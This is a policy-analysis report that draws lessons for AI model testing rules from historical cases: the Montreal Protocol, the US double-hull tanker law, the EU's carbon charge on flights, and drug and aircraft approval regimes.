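Two months after the Vienna meeting, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. The models hadn't predicted this, and most scientists still regarded the "ozone hole" as an anomaly during the treaty talks, according to Benedick. The discovery nonetheless revived public attention to ozone loss. Around 150 scientists from several countries had meanwhile been working on a joint assessment, which gave governments common evidence to argue from.

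American companies also faced a legal threat. In 1977 Congress had told EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer and endanger health. NRDC sued the agency, and a court order set a deadline for EPA to decide whether it needed to restrict CFCs further. A manager at DuPont and the director of the Alliance, which represented about 500 CFC producers and users, concluded that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. In September 1986 the Alliance accepted international limits.

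DuPont had commercial reasons to prefer a treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe found that its main CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, but few customers would buy them while CFCs were still available. Further American rules would have left European rivals free to keep selling CFCs abroad, whereas a treaty could create a market for substitutes in every country. European companies suspected that the Americans had already developed substitutes in secret.

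### The decision in Washington

By early 1987 the State Department and EPA wanted deep cuts in CFCs, while the Interior Department and some White House officials doubted the science. According to Benedick, opponents suggested that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses. Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers then estimated that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits about a hundred times the costs, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). A further 30% cut also appeared worthwhile. In late June Reagan sided with the State Department and EPA on every disputed point.

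The EPA also estimated what would happen if the United States made the treaty's cuts alone. Sunstein takes these figures from the economist Scott Barrett. Monetary amounts are in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Treaty in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |
| Benefits to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
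| Costs to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |

By these estimates, the United States would have gained enormously by acting alone, so it had no reason to cheat on a treaty and no need to wait for one. But acting alone would only have delayed the damage to the ozone layer, with little effect on its condition in 2100. Preventing the damage required an international agreement.

Sunstein concludes that this calculation of self-interest largely explains American support for the treaty. The estimates are less solid than they look because they include deaths as far ahead as 2165 and give unusual weight to the distant future. In a response summarised alongside Sunstein's article in a 2008 edition, the lawyer Daniel Magraw disputes that cost-benefit analysis is a reliable method. Self-interest alone also can't explain the timing, because the United States imposed no major new limits on CFCs between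 1978 and the treaty. The benefits could affect policy only once officials recognised them, and in the early 1980s the best available science made them look small.

### What the treaty required

The United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. They agreed to freeze their production and consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989 and to halve them by 1998. The cut was a compromise between the 95% cut the United States had proposed and the freeze the Europeans preferred. The countries also agreed to freeze their use of halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers.

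The United States asked for its 1978 ban to count towards its cuts. Other countries refused because it was still the largest consumer, according to a memo that the Domestic Policy Council, a White House committee, sent Reagan that June. He dropped the request. A report by the Pacific Northwest Laboratory noted that other countries could meet the early limits by restricting aerosols, which the United States had already done. Resources' *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* suggests that measuring cuts from 1986 levels may therefore have made compliance cheaper for Europe. A country that tests AI models early is less likely to be put at a disadvantage for acting first, since a later agreement would presumably require tests rather than percentage cuts from a recent year.

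Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty and, later, stop exporting to them. The memo to Reagan supported such limits so that countries wouldn't profit from staying out and American industry wouldn't suffer from taking part. DuPont had warned that production might otherwise move to countries that hadn't signed. As more countries joined, the limits put more pressure on those outside, which had fewer places to buy or sell CFCs. Barrett puts more weight than Sunstein does on leakage and enforcement in explaining why the treaty worked.

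Poorer countries needed a different incentive. An Indian diplomat had told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution", and India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had caused over 90% of the CFC emissions. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, during which they could increase their CFC use up to a limit. In 1990 the richer members agreed to set up a fund to help pay for the switch away from CFCs. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

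The treaty's limits were soon out of date. In March 1988 an international panel found that ozone had already thinned over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. At a meeting in London in 1990, members agreed to end production by 2000. In February 1992 President George Bush said that the United States would stop by the end of 1995 whatever other countries did, and asked them to speed up too. That November, in Copenhagen, the members adopted a deadline of 1996 for all but essential uses, with more time for poorer countries.

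Every country has now ratified the protocol, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover within decades. In 2016, members extended it to cover hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes for CFCs that turned out to warm the climate.

### Did the ban lead to the treaty?

The ban gave American negotiators a specific rule to propose and showed that manufacturers could give up the largest use of CFCs cheaply. That evidence was useful to Europe, which could make its first cuts in the same way, but it was of little use for judging refrigeration. The ban also weakened American producers' CFC business, so they had less to lose from a treaty.

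But for the first seven years, the evidence better fits the view that the ban slowed further action. The ban satisfied the public, and companies stopped working on substitutes while other uses of CFCs grew. National AI tests could falsely reassure the public in the same way if they covered only the risks that were cheapest to fix.

New science, the ozone hole and the prospect of further American rules revived the issue. That prospect came from the 1977 law, which required the EPA to respond to new evidence and let a campaign group sue it if it didn't. National law therefore seems to have helped the treaty more through the threat of new rules than through the ban already in force.

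American officials were wary of carrying out the threat. In November 1986 John Negroponte, an assistant secretary of state, warned that acting before an agreement "could undercut the global control effort". His memo is among the papers attached to Benedick's *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1987). The memo is some of the best evidence for seeking agreement first, but Negroponte was writing days before formal talks on limits that the main American producers already favoured, and neither condition held in 1978.

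If the United States had waited for an international agreement, it would have kept releasing CFCs that can last for a century. Assuming aerosol releases would otherwise have stayed at their 1977 level, a 95% cut over nine years would have prevented about 1.2 million tonnes of emissions, well over a year's world production. The true figure is probably lower, since consumers were already giving up the sprays. There is no sign that waiting would have produced an earlier treaty.

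### How far the case applies to AI

Fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated CFC production, and the leaders could expect to profit from the substitutes. A few companies also dominate frontier AI, but safety testing wouldn't give them a more expensive product to sell. Their reason to want foreign rivals tested would be closer to DuPont's fear of facing strict rules alone.

CFCs were easier to monitor than AI models are. The industry already collected reliable production figures, and governments could set a limit in tonnes, whereas testers have no equally accepted measure of how dangerous a model is. Replacing CFCs also cost each buyer little, because the chemicals made up a small part of the price of a refrigerator. AI testing may share that advantage if it is as cheap as Belfield expects, but nobody has produced an estimate of its benefits comparable to the one that persuaded Reagan's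 economists.

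## Entry rules for oil tankers and for airlines

The members of the Montreal Protocol put pressure on non-members by limiting trade with them. A country can apply similar pressure before any treaty exists by turning away foreign ships or aircraft that don't follow its rules. The United States did this with oil tankers in 1990, and other governments agreed to a similar international rule within two years. The European Union tried it with airlines in 2012, but suspended the rule for long-haul flights before the first payments were due.

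### The American double-hull law

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil, according to the US National Academies. Nearly all tankers at the time lacked a full double hull, which puts a second wall of steel and an empty space between the cargo and the sea. In August 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which required a double hull on any tanker of more than 5,000 gross tons that was ordered after June of that year and carried oil in American waters.

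Owners of existing ships had more time. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) sets out the schedule, which began in 1995 and depended on a ship's size and age. From 2000, the largest class of single-hull tankers had to leave the American trade at 23 years old. All single-hull tankers above 5,000 gross tons had to leave after 2010, or by 2015 if they had a double bottom or double sides. But until 2015 a ship without a double hull could unload at a deepwater port offshore, or into smaller vessels at sea. The council found that this exemption and the later international rules had together "virtually nullified" the age limit for large single-hull tankers.

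The law applied to ships under any flag. In 1990 the United States bought roughly a quarter of the oil traded between countries, and most of its imports came by sea, as Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem* noted. A tanker can work for 25 years or more and may carry oil to several continents. An owner who ordered a new single-hull ship would have lost access to the largest importing country for most of the ship's life. Bradford's condition, that making separate versions is too expensive, therefore held unusually well for tankers.

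### From American law to international rule

In November 1990 the United States asked the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, to require double hulls everywhere. IMO members already had a treaty on pollution from ships, MARPOL, which they could amend quickly. Amendments take effect on a set date unless enough governments object, so they don't need ratification by dozens of parliaments. The members adopted the double-hull rules in IMO's *Resolution MEPC.52(32)* (1992) on 6 March 1992, 19 months after Congress acted. The rules took effect in July 1993.

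The international version was weaker. It accepted some alternatives to a double hull and let many existing tankers sail until they were 30 years old, so the last single-hull ships might have traded until 2023. The United States never accepted the parts that differed from its own law, so it got an international rule without having to relax its own. It reserved its position in 1992 and again when IMO members changed the rules in 2001, according to Marine Link, and kept the Oil Pollution Act as its standard for tankers entering its waters.

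Because the two sets of rules differed, an owner could send a ship that was too old for American ports somewhere else. The Prestige, a single-hull tanker that broke up off Spain in November 2002, was 26 years old, three years over the American limit for a ship of its size. Spain's coast was still exposed to a risk that the United States had largely excluded from its own ports. American law may not have pushed the ship towards Europe, though, since few tankers over 25 had called at American ports even before the law.

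European governments then used the same method. After the tanker Erika sank off Brittany in December 1999, the European Commission proposed to phase out single hulls on roughly the American timetable. More than a year later, in April 2001, IMO members agreed to remove most single-hull tankers by 2015, edie reported. When the Prestige sank, Spain and France, without waiting for the IMO, began ordering older single-hull tankers carrying heavy fuel oil out of waters up to 200 nautical miles from their coasts. At a hearing on the phase-out, Senator John McCain said that these actions had raised concerns about the transport of oil (U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 108-842*). The EU passed a faster phase-out in July 2003. That December, IMO members revised their schedule again and brought the main deadline forward to 2010, according to IMO's *Tanker safety*.

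The international rules also allowed stricter national ones. Under the 2001 changes, a government could let some newer single-hull ships under its flag trade after 2015, until they were 25 years old, but any other country could bar those ships from its ports (University of Oregon).

### What double hulls cost and prevented

The National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations*, the final chapter of the 1998 study, estimated that replacing the world's single-hull fleet with double-hull tankers and running them for 20 years would cost about $30 billion more than doing the same with single-hull tankers. That is $1.5 billion a year, or roughly ten cents for each barrel carried by sea, when a barrel sold for about $20.

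Exxon spent about $2 billion cleaning up after the Exxon Valdez. On clean-up costs alone, double hulls would have to prevent about 15 disasters of that size in 20 years to pay for themselves. This estimate leaves out the harm to wildlife and fishing, which could change the conclusion. But it is a reason not to treat a rule's spread around the world as proof that it was good value.

The early fall in spills is weak evidence for double hulls. American waters had 18 spills of more than a million gallons from tankers and barges between 1973 and 1990, and none from 1991 to 1995. The phase-out of single hulls only began in 1995, so it can't explain the improvement. According to the study, the higher liability for spills that the same Act introduced had probably made owners more careful, and better inspections had helped too.

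They used models of collisions and groundings to estimate the effect of the hulls themselves. They projected that a fully double-hull fleet would have four-fifths fewer spills from such accidents and lose two-thirds less oil in them. These accidents accounted for about 70% of the oil spilled from tankers and barges, so the total spilled would fall by a little under half.

Later experience is consistent with the projection but does not prove it. Large tanker spills worldwide fell from about eight a year in the 1990s to about two a year in the 2010s, but navigation and inspection also improved over that period. According to NOAA (2014), the American ocean agency, the double-hull tanker SKS Satilla struck a submerged oil rig in 2009 and suffered a huge gash in its hull, but no oil escaped.

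Congress had also required double hulls before shipbuilders had much experience with them. More than half of the new double-hull tankers below 160,000 tonnes had tanks running the full width of the ship, which could make them unstable during loading, but all of them met the regulations. The study suggested rules based on how a ship performs in an accident, but warned that these would take years to write, while owners went on ordering the flawed designs.

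### Charging foreign airlines for carbon

The EU's emissions trading system makes companies hand over an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and limits the number of allowances. In 2008 the EU decided to include every flight to or from its airports, starting in 2012. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol had left international aviation to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, but ICAO's members had still not agreed on any binding limit or charge.

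An airline flying from Beijing to Frankfurt would need allowances for the whole journey, including the parts over China and Russia. American airlines argued that the EU had no right to regulate emissions outside its own airspace. In December 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against them. It held that the law applied only to aircraft that used an EU airport, and that the EU could make the charge a condition of using one, even if much of the flight took place elsewhere.

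The governments that objected kept objecting after the ruling. In February 2012 China forbade its airlines to take part without official permission, and Airbus complained that China was holding up aircraft orders. Officials from more than 20 countries met in Moscow that month and drew up a list of possible countermeasures. In the United States, both parties in Congress supported a bill that would let the transport secretary forbid American airlines to comply. On 12 November 2012 the European Commission proposed to "stop the clock", which would exempt flights between Europe and the rest of the world while ICAO worked on a global measure. President Obama still signed the American bill two weeks later.

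### CORSIA and its critics

ICAO's members agreed on that measure, the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA), in October 2016. Under CORSIA, airlines pay for projects elsewhere that are supposed to cut emissions, such as cleaner cooking stoves, and use the resulting credits to offset some of their own emissions. Opponents of the EU's original rule accept that it helped bring about the agreement. Marie Owens Thomsen, chief economist of the airlines' trade association IATA, wrote that Europe can take credit for its part in it (Owens Thomsen (2026), in *Europe and the ETS*).

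But CORSIA is far weaker than the rule it replaced on long-haul routes. Airlines need to offset only emissions above 85% of the 2019 level. *EU Aviation between Crisis and Climate Policy* (Brazzola 2026) reports that credits cost about $10 to $22 a tonne, compared with €66 to €93 for an EU allowance. If international aviation emitted as much as it did in 2019, it would have to offset 15% of its emissions, at an average cost of $1.50 to $3.30 for each tonne emitted. Within Europe an airline now pays the full allowance price for every tonne, because the EU ended free allowances for aviation in 2026.

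The scheme has also been slow to start. Because of the pandemic, airlines had nothing to offset from 2021 to 2023, and they have until January 2028 to hand in credits for 2024 to 2026. Barata, Ramirez and Piris-Cabezas, in *CORSIA at a crossroads*, report that airlines will need 100 to 150 million credits by then, but only about 41 million existed in July 2026. They work for the Environmental Defense Fund, which supports the scheme. Transport & Environment, a Brussels campaign group, wants the EU's system to replace CORSIA on flights from Europe. Its *Flying blind* reports that UN reviewers found most of the available credits don't represent real cuts. It also reports that neither China nor the United States has put the scheme into national law.

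Brazzola estimates that CORSIA covers about 60% of international aviation emissions. IATA (2026) estimates 85%, probably because it counts large countries that are due to join in 2027, when the scheme becomes mandatory for them. The number of participating countries will rise from 88 in 2021 to 134 in 2027, according to ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter July 2026* (2026). But ICAO can't force a country to take part, and wider coverage wouldn't by itself raise the price of a credit.

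### The EU's second attempt

EU law required the Commission to judge by July 2026 whether CORSIA was good enough. In its *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026), the Commission concluded that governments had not yet strengthened the scheme enough. It proposed charging for flights from Europe to airports within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt, starting in 2029. Airlines could deduct what they had paid under CORSIA. In 2032 the Commission would review the scheme again, and could then drop the extension or seek to include all departing flights.

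The line takes in Istanbul and Dubai but leaves out the United States and China. Including the nearer airports makes economic sense because passengers could otherwise avoid the charge on a long journey by changing planes there, a form of leakage. But the Commission had first planned to cover all departing flights, according to officials interviewed by the Financial Times (Exame's *Nova regra da UE para aviação cobra emissões* (2026)). Some of its departments feared retaliation. Transport & Environment's *What the 2026 ETS review means for transport* calculates that the compromise would raise coverage from 44% to about 59% of the emissions from flights leaving Europe.

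Even this smaller plan has met resistance. The US transport department said it was "deeply concerned", although the plan leaves out flights to America, according to GreenAir News. In November Saudi Arabia, supported by Kuwait, Qatar and Egypt, asked ICAO's members to back CORSIA as the only scheme for international flights (Reuters' *European emissions proposal faces Middle East pushback at UN aviation agency*). France and five other EU member states had already warned in June that going beyond CORSIA could weaken other countries' commitment to it (Council of the EU's *Publication of the ETS Aviation Commission's evaluation report* (2026)). The European Parliament and the member states still have to approve the proposal, and Barata and colleagues expect talks to last into 2027.

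Opponents now use the international agreement as an argument against stricter regional rules. ICAO (2026) objects that a unilateral extension would be "inconsistent with CORSIA's objective". Brazzola recalls that many in the airline industry regarded CORSIA as inadequate until recently, whereas IATA and the European airlines' association now defend it as the global solution. Europe's early action thus helped to produce an agreement that makes it harder for Europe to do more. The tanker rules did not have this effect, because they allowed countries to keep stricter standards at their ports.

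### Why the responses differed

The EU's 2003 tanker rules are a useful third case because they succeeded, while the EU's attempt to regulate aircraft nine years later failed.

| | US tanker law, 1990 | EU tanker rules, 2003 | EU charge on flights, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bore the cost | Shipowners and oil buyers | Shipowners and oil buyers | Airlines and passengers, with some of the money going to EU governments |
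| Reach abroad | Design of foreign ships | Design of foreign ships, and some ships passing offshore | Emissions over other countries and the high seas |
| Main objectors | Shipowners and countries that register ships | Shipowners and countries that register ships | Governments including the United States, China, India and Russia |
| International body | Had a treaty ready to amend | Had a treaty ready to amend | Had no binding measure |
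| Time until an international rule | 19 months | About 5 months | About 8 years from the 2008 law |

The size of the cost explains little of the difference between the two cases, because ten cents a barrel and the charge on flights were both small. In 2012 airlines were to get more than four-fifths of their allowances free, and the rest cost less than €10 a tonne for most of the year, so the charge would have added at most a few euros to a long-haul ticket. It could have become much larger, though. American Action Forum's *U.S.-EU Aviation Carbon-price Battle Ahead* (2026) estimates that covering all departing flights from 2032 would cost American airlines at least €9 billion a year. This seems high, since Transport & Environment estimates that the existing exemptions saved all airlines together about €8.5 billion in 2025.

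Who received the money probably mattered more. No government collects anything when an owner buys a double hull, but EU governments would have sold allowances to foreign airlines, which made the charge look like a tax on other countries' companies. The American tanker law was also expected to be harder on American owners than on foreign ones, because ships in the US coastal trade usually stay in service longer and more of them would have to be retired early. That made it difficult to call the law protectionist.

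The main legal complaint about the charge on flights was that it reached beyond the territory of the governments imposing it. But both tanker rules also reached abroad by changing how foreign shipyards built foreign ships, and Spain and France went further by turning away ships that never intended to enter their ports. IMO members responded by tightening the rules. Governments may be more tolerant of a country protecting its own beaches than of one charging for emissions over someone else's land. The complaint gave the airlines' defenders a principle to unite around, but it can't fully explain why the two cases turned out differently.

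The objectors' power fits the evidence better. Greece, Panama or Liberia could complain about tanker rules, but their ships needed cargoes bound for America and Europe. The United States had little reason to fight the European tanker rules, since its own law was already strict. In 2012 the EU faced governments that could cancel aircraft orders or restrict its airlines' flights. The 2026 proposal also supports this explanation. Aoife O'Leary of the campaign group Opportunity Green told GreenAir News that including North Africa, which has relatively little traffic with Europe, shows that the plan is about power and not climate. She overlooks the problem of passengers changing planes, but that problem doesn't explain why direct flights to New York are exempt.

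Having an international body already in place made the tanker agreements much faster, but that isn't enough when a powerful government objects. In October 2025 the IMO's members were due to vote on another amendment to MARPOL, which would have introduced a carbon charge for ships. The United States threatened supporters of the charge with tariffs and other penalties, and a majority voted to postpone the decision for a year. Reluctance among ICAO's most powerful members may also partly explain why it moved slowly before 2012. With so few cases, nobody can cleanly separate the effect of an existing body from the effect of the major powers' attitudes, but a first mover seems to need those powers at least to tolerate its rule, and an existing treaty then saves years.

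A rule that AI models must pass a test before deployment in the United States would resemble the tanker law more than the charge on flights. American developers would bear much of the cost, and no government would profit from it. The rule would apply only to models offered to Americans, and companies could still offer untested ones elsewhere, so other governments would have less reason to complain of interference. China could still retaliate, especially if the tests were harder on its developers than on American ones. The biggest difference from tankers is that no international body has a treaty on AI testing that it could quickly amend, so an international rule could take many years, while foreign companies might comply with the American rule within months. If governments negotiate an international rule, the United States would have good reason to insist that each country may keep stricter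 tests, as it did with its tanker law.

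## Aircraft and medicines: national approval before release

Unlike a tanker's second hull, the safety of a drug or an airliner can't be checked just by looking, so governments make the manufacturer test each new product and submit the results before anyone may sell or fly it. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this approval regulation and defines it as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's power to veto what the company does next. Approval regulation is the closest precedent for the later stage of Hassabis's plan and for the aviation-style agency that Amodei wants.

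### Two disasters and the American drug laws

In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of a new antibacterial drug without testing it. The solvent was a toxic chemical related to antifreeze, and more than 100 people died, many of them children, according to *Part II* of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) own history. A bill to regulate drugs had been in Congress for five years when it finally passed in June 1938. It required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

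The law had large gaps. A company could sell a new drug if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. It could also give an unapproved drug to doctors for research, and Seidman found in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that almost nobody supervised these trials.

Both gaps mattered when an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a German sedative that doctors in many countries gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. The drug caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, thought the evidence of safety was too weak, and she kept asking for more so that the 60 days never ran out. But the company had already sent over 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 doctors as an experiment, and about 20,000 Americans received them. Seidman counts ten babies born with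 deformities as a result. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* gives an American total of 17, which presumably includes babies whose mothers got the drug abroad.

The 1938 law probably spared thousands of American children, even though there was no treaty and most other countries had no similar law. Seidman attributes much of this success to luck and one official's courage, which no system should count on.

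In October 1962 Congress unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which ended automatic approval, gave the FDA control over human trials and required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The effectiveness requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which did work as a sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drug prices and exaggerated advertising claims since 1959, and Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubted that Kefauver's plan to regulate such claims would have become law without the thalidomide disaster. A legislature in a hurry may pass whatever bill is already in front of it, which is a reason to work out AI rules before an accident.

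### How long other countries took

| Requirement | United States | Elsewhere | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety review before sale | 1938 | Britain, 1963 (voluntary) | 25 years |
| Official approval before sale | 1938 | European Community directive, 1965 | 27 years |
| Official approval before sale | 1938 | Britain, 1971 | 33 years |
| Proof that the drug works | 1962 | Britain, 1971 | 9 years |

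The thalidomide disaster did more than the American example to persuade these governments. *A review of the differences and similarities between generic drugs* traces the European directive of January 1965 to a determination to prevent another. West Germany, where the drug came from, still didn't require full proof of safety and effectiveness until 1978. The size of the American market hadn't forced other countries to adopt similar rules, because a company could meet American requirements for the drugs it sold there and ignore them elsewhere.

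Britain began with a voluntary scheme, much as Hassabis proposes for AI. Its Committee on Safety of Drugs started reviewing new medicines in 1963, and Parliament made licensing compulsory in the Medicines Act of 1968 (Mikami, 2017, *Orphans in the Market*). The Act took effect in 1971, so the voluntary stage lasted eight years, although a disaster had just shown why the country needed a law. Thousands of older drugs stayed on sale without further review, and officials did not finish checking them until 1990, according to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*. An AI law that covered only new models would leave a similar gap.

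Once European governments had their own systems, they didn't compete to be the most lenient. Carpenter and Ezell point out that Europe long accepted weaker trials and thinner evidence than the United States but then moved towards American standards, and many observers now consider European rules stricter.

### What strict approval cost

Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs based on a chemical not previously sold as a medicine) a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how much of this fall was due to the 1962 amendments, Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to fit an equation relating the number of new drugs to the size of the market, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already introduced. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole decline to the law.

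Peltzman then estimated what patients had gained and lost. If exaggerated claims had been fooling doctors before 1962, demand for a new drug should have dropped as they learned the truth. It hardly did, so he concluded that doctors had wasted little on useless drugs. In Seidman's summary, the law saved patients about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but cost them $300 million to $400 million through fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million through weaker competition. Peltzman compared the net loss to a tax of 5% to 10% on all drug purchases.

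At a Senate hearing in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson rejected Peltzman's method. He argued that doctors prescribed some drugs far too often, so sales were a poor guide to medical value. This is a serious objection to Peltzman's estimate of the benefits, but it doesn't explain why so many fewer drugs appeared.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, offered other explanations for the decline in new American drugs. Researchers might have used up the easier discoveries. Thalidomide had made doctors and companies more cautious, and better safety tests would have raised costs under any law. Peltzman's equation included none of these factors, so its estimate of the amendments' effect included everything it couldn't explain. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had similar companies but didn't require proof of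 effectiveness until 1971. New drugs became rarer there too. However, many drugs sold in Britain came from American laboratories, so some of the British decline may have been an effect of the American law.

Other critics complained of a "drug lag", in which useful medicines reached Americans later than patients elsewhere. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs introduced in the United States and Britain from 1962 to 1971, and concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained by being more cautious. FDA officials told Nelson's committee that Americans lacked no important drug known to be safe and effective. Seidman noted that this claim was nearly circular, because the FDA decided which drugs counted as known to be safe and effective. The head of the FDA's drug bureau retracted the claim in 1974.

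The law wasn't the only cause of the lag. The FDA approved no new heart or circulation drugs between 1968 and 1972, and FDA staff told Seidman that one deeply suspicious official had been able to block them. *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* adds that new management later cleared a backlog of blood-pressure drugs. Faster approval also had dangers. Peltzman named practolol, a heart drug, as one that British patients could get and Americans could not. It turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

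Congress later sped up reviews without dropping the requirement for proof. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency has to meet deadlines. *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* estimates that the faster reviews were worth $18 billion to $31 billion, and that the harm from reduced safety was at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. Even the lowest estimate of the benefit exceeds the highest estimate of the harm. Reviewers have also become more flexible. According to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, more than half of the products approved between 1980 and 2022 had a special designation or used a faster route.

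People still cite Peltzman as evidence that strict review causes deaths. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, a 2026 article, credits his 1973 paper with finding that the amendments had not measurably improved safety. The 1973 paper explicitly leaves safety out, though Peltzman did reach that conclusion in a longer study. Seidman calls the analysis behind it highly speculative because nobody knows how many disasters the law prevented.

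For AI, the most useful part of this evidence is the difference between testing for safety and testing for effectiveness. For two decades under the 1938 law, American companies had to prove only that new drugs were safe, and they introduced them at a high rate. Grabowski and colleagues found no statistically significant drop in research productivity after Britain began safety reviews in 1963, though they had only 11 years of data. The heavy burden came after 1962, when American companies also had to prove that their drugs worked. Nobody is proposing that AI developers prove their models useful, so their burden should be closer to that of the 1938 law.

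Approval requirements might grow over time. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a new product in 1938, 430 for one in 1958 and about 72,000 for one in 1968. Officials also have more reason to fear criticism for approving a product than for failing to approve one. An FDA commissioner said that Congress had often held hearings to criticise an approval but never, as far as the agency could find, to investigate a failure to approve. A fixed deadline would make an AI testing body less likely to become steadily more demanding.

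### Common tests but separate decisions

By the 1980s a company with a new drug often had to repeat trials or rewrite its application for each major market. In April 1990 regulators and drug companies from the United States, Europe and Japan founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), 52 years after the first American safety reviews. ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021) dates the council's guideline on running clinical trials to 1996 and its common format for applications to 2000. Companies help to draft the guidelines, but only regulators can vote to adopt them. By June 2026 the council had 25 members and 43 observers, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026). China's drug regulator is a member and won a seat on the management committee in 2018.

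The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) lets a drug company use much of the same evidence in many countries, but each country's regulator still decides whether to approve the drug. This approach would be realistic for AI because governments that distrust one another could agree on how to test models without agreeing on which ones to allow.

Mutual recognition goes further and has been harder to achieve. In 1975 the European Community set up a procedure for members to recognise one another's drug approvals. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to accept each other's inspections of drug factories, but the arrangement only began working in 2017. They still decide separately on new drugs.

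### Aircraft certificates and the Chicago Convention

In aviation, a treaty preceded American law. The Paris Convention of 1919 required a certificate of airworthiness for aircraft flying between its member countries. The United States signed but never ratified it, and had no federal safety rules for civil aircraft until the Air Commerce Act of 1926. Aircraft makers had lobbied for that law because they thought few people would fly without it. The Commerce Department approved its first aircraft design the next year.

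In December 1944, 52 countries signed the Chicago Convention, which replaced the Paris treaty and created ICAO. Member countries must accept each other's certificates of airworthiness for visiting aircraft if the certificates were issued under rules that meet ICAO's minimum standards. ICAO does not certify aircraft, and its standards are too general to determine whether a particular airliner is safe. National regulators write the detailed codes. When European authorities drew up a joint code for large airliners in the 1970s, they based it on the American one. Hassabis hopes for roughly the same with AI tests, but the Europeans already had engineers who could judge the American rules and change them.

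The convention doesn't oblige a country to accept a foreign design for its own airlines. Countries arrange that through bilateral agreements. The United States made one with Canada in 1929, and its agreement with the EU took effect in 2011. The regulator in the manufacturer's country does most of the evaluation, and the other country's regulator concentrates on new or unusual features before issuing its own approval. This avoids much duplicated testing.

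Governments don't extend this trust automatically. China certified its C919 airliner in 2022, but the head of the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, said in 2025 that European approval would take another three to six years. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, also checks whether foreign regulators can supervise their countries' airlines. In 2014 it downgraded India, partly because the Indian regulator had too few full-time inspectors. The downgrade prevented Indian airlines from adding flights to the United States. India hired more inspectors and regained its rating in 2015.

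### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 people had this role, supervised by an FAA office of just over 40. These employees know the aircraft well, but their employer wants it approved on time.

Boeing designed the 737 MAX as an update of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. The software relied on a single sensor. During development Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, but key FAA officials didn't learn of the change. EASA had relied largely on the FAA's work when it approved the MAX, so it repeated the FAA's mistake.

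On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia after a faulty sensor reading set off the software, killing 189 people. The FAA told pilots how to respond to such a failure but let the aircraft keep flying. That December it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157.

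China grounded the aircraft the next day. The EU and many other governments followed on 12 March. The FAA still maintained that day that it had no basis for grounding the MAX, but did so on 13 March. For the previous half-century, other regulators had usually waited for the FAA's judgement on American aircraft.

Nine foreign authorities, including China's, then joined the FAA and NASA in a review of how the FAA had certified the aircraft. They found that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it. EASA carried out its own analysis and test flights before approving the MAX's return on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. Boeing also agreed to develop an additional source of the sensor data. China issued its technical approval in December 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023. Poor relations with Washington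 may have lengthened that delay.

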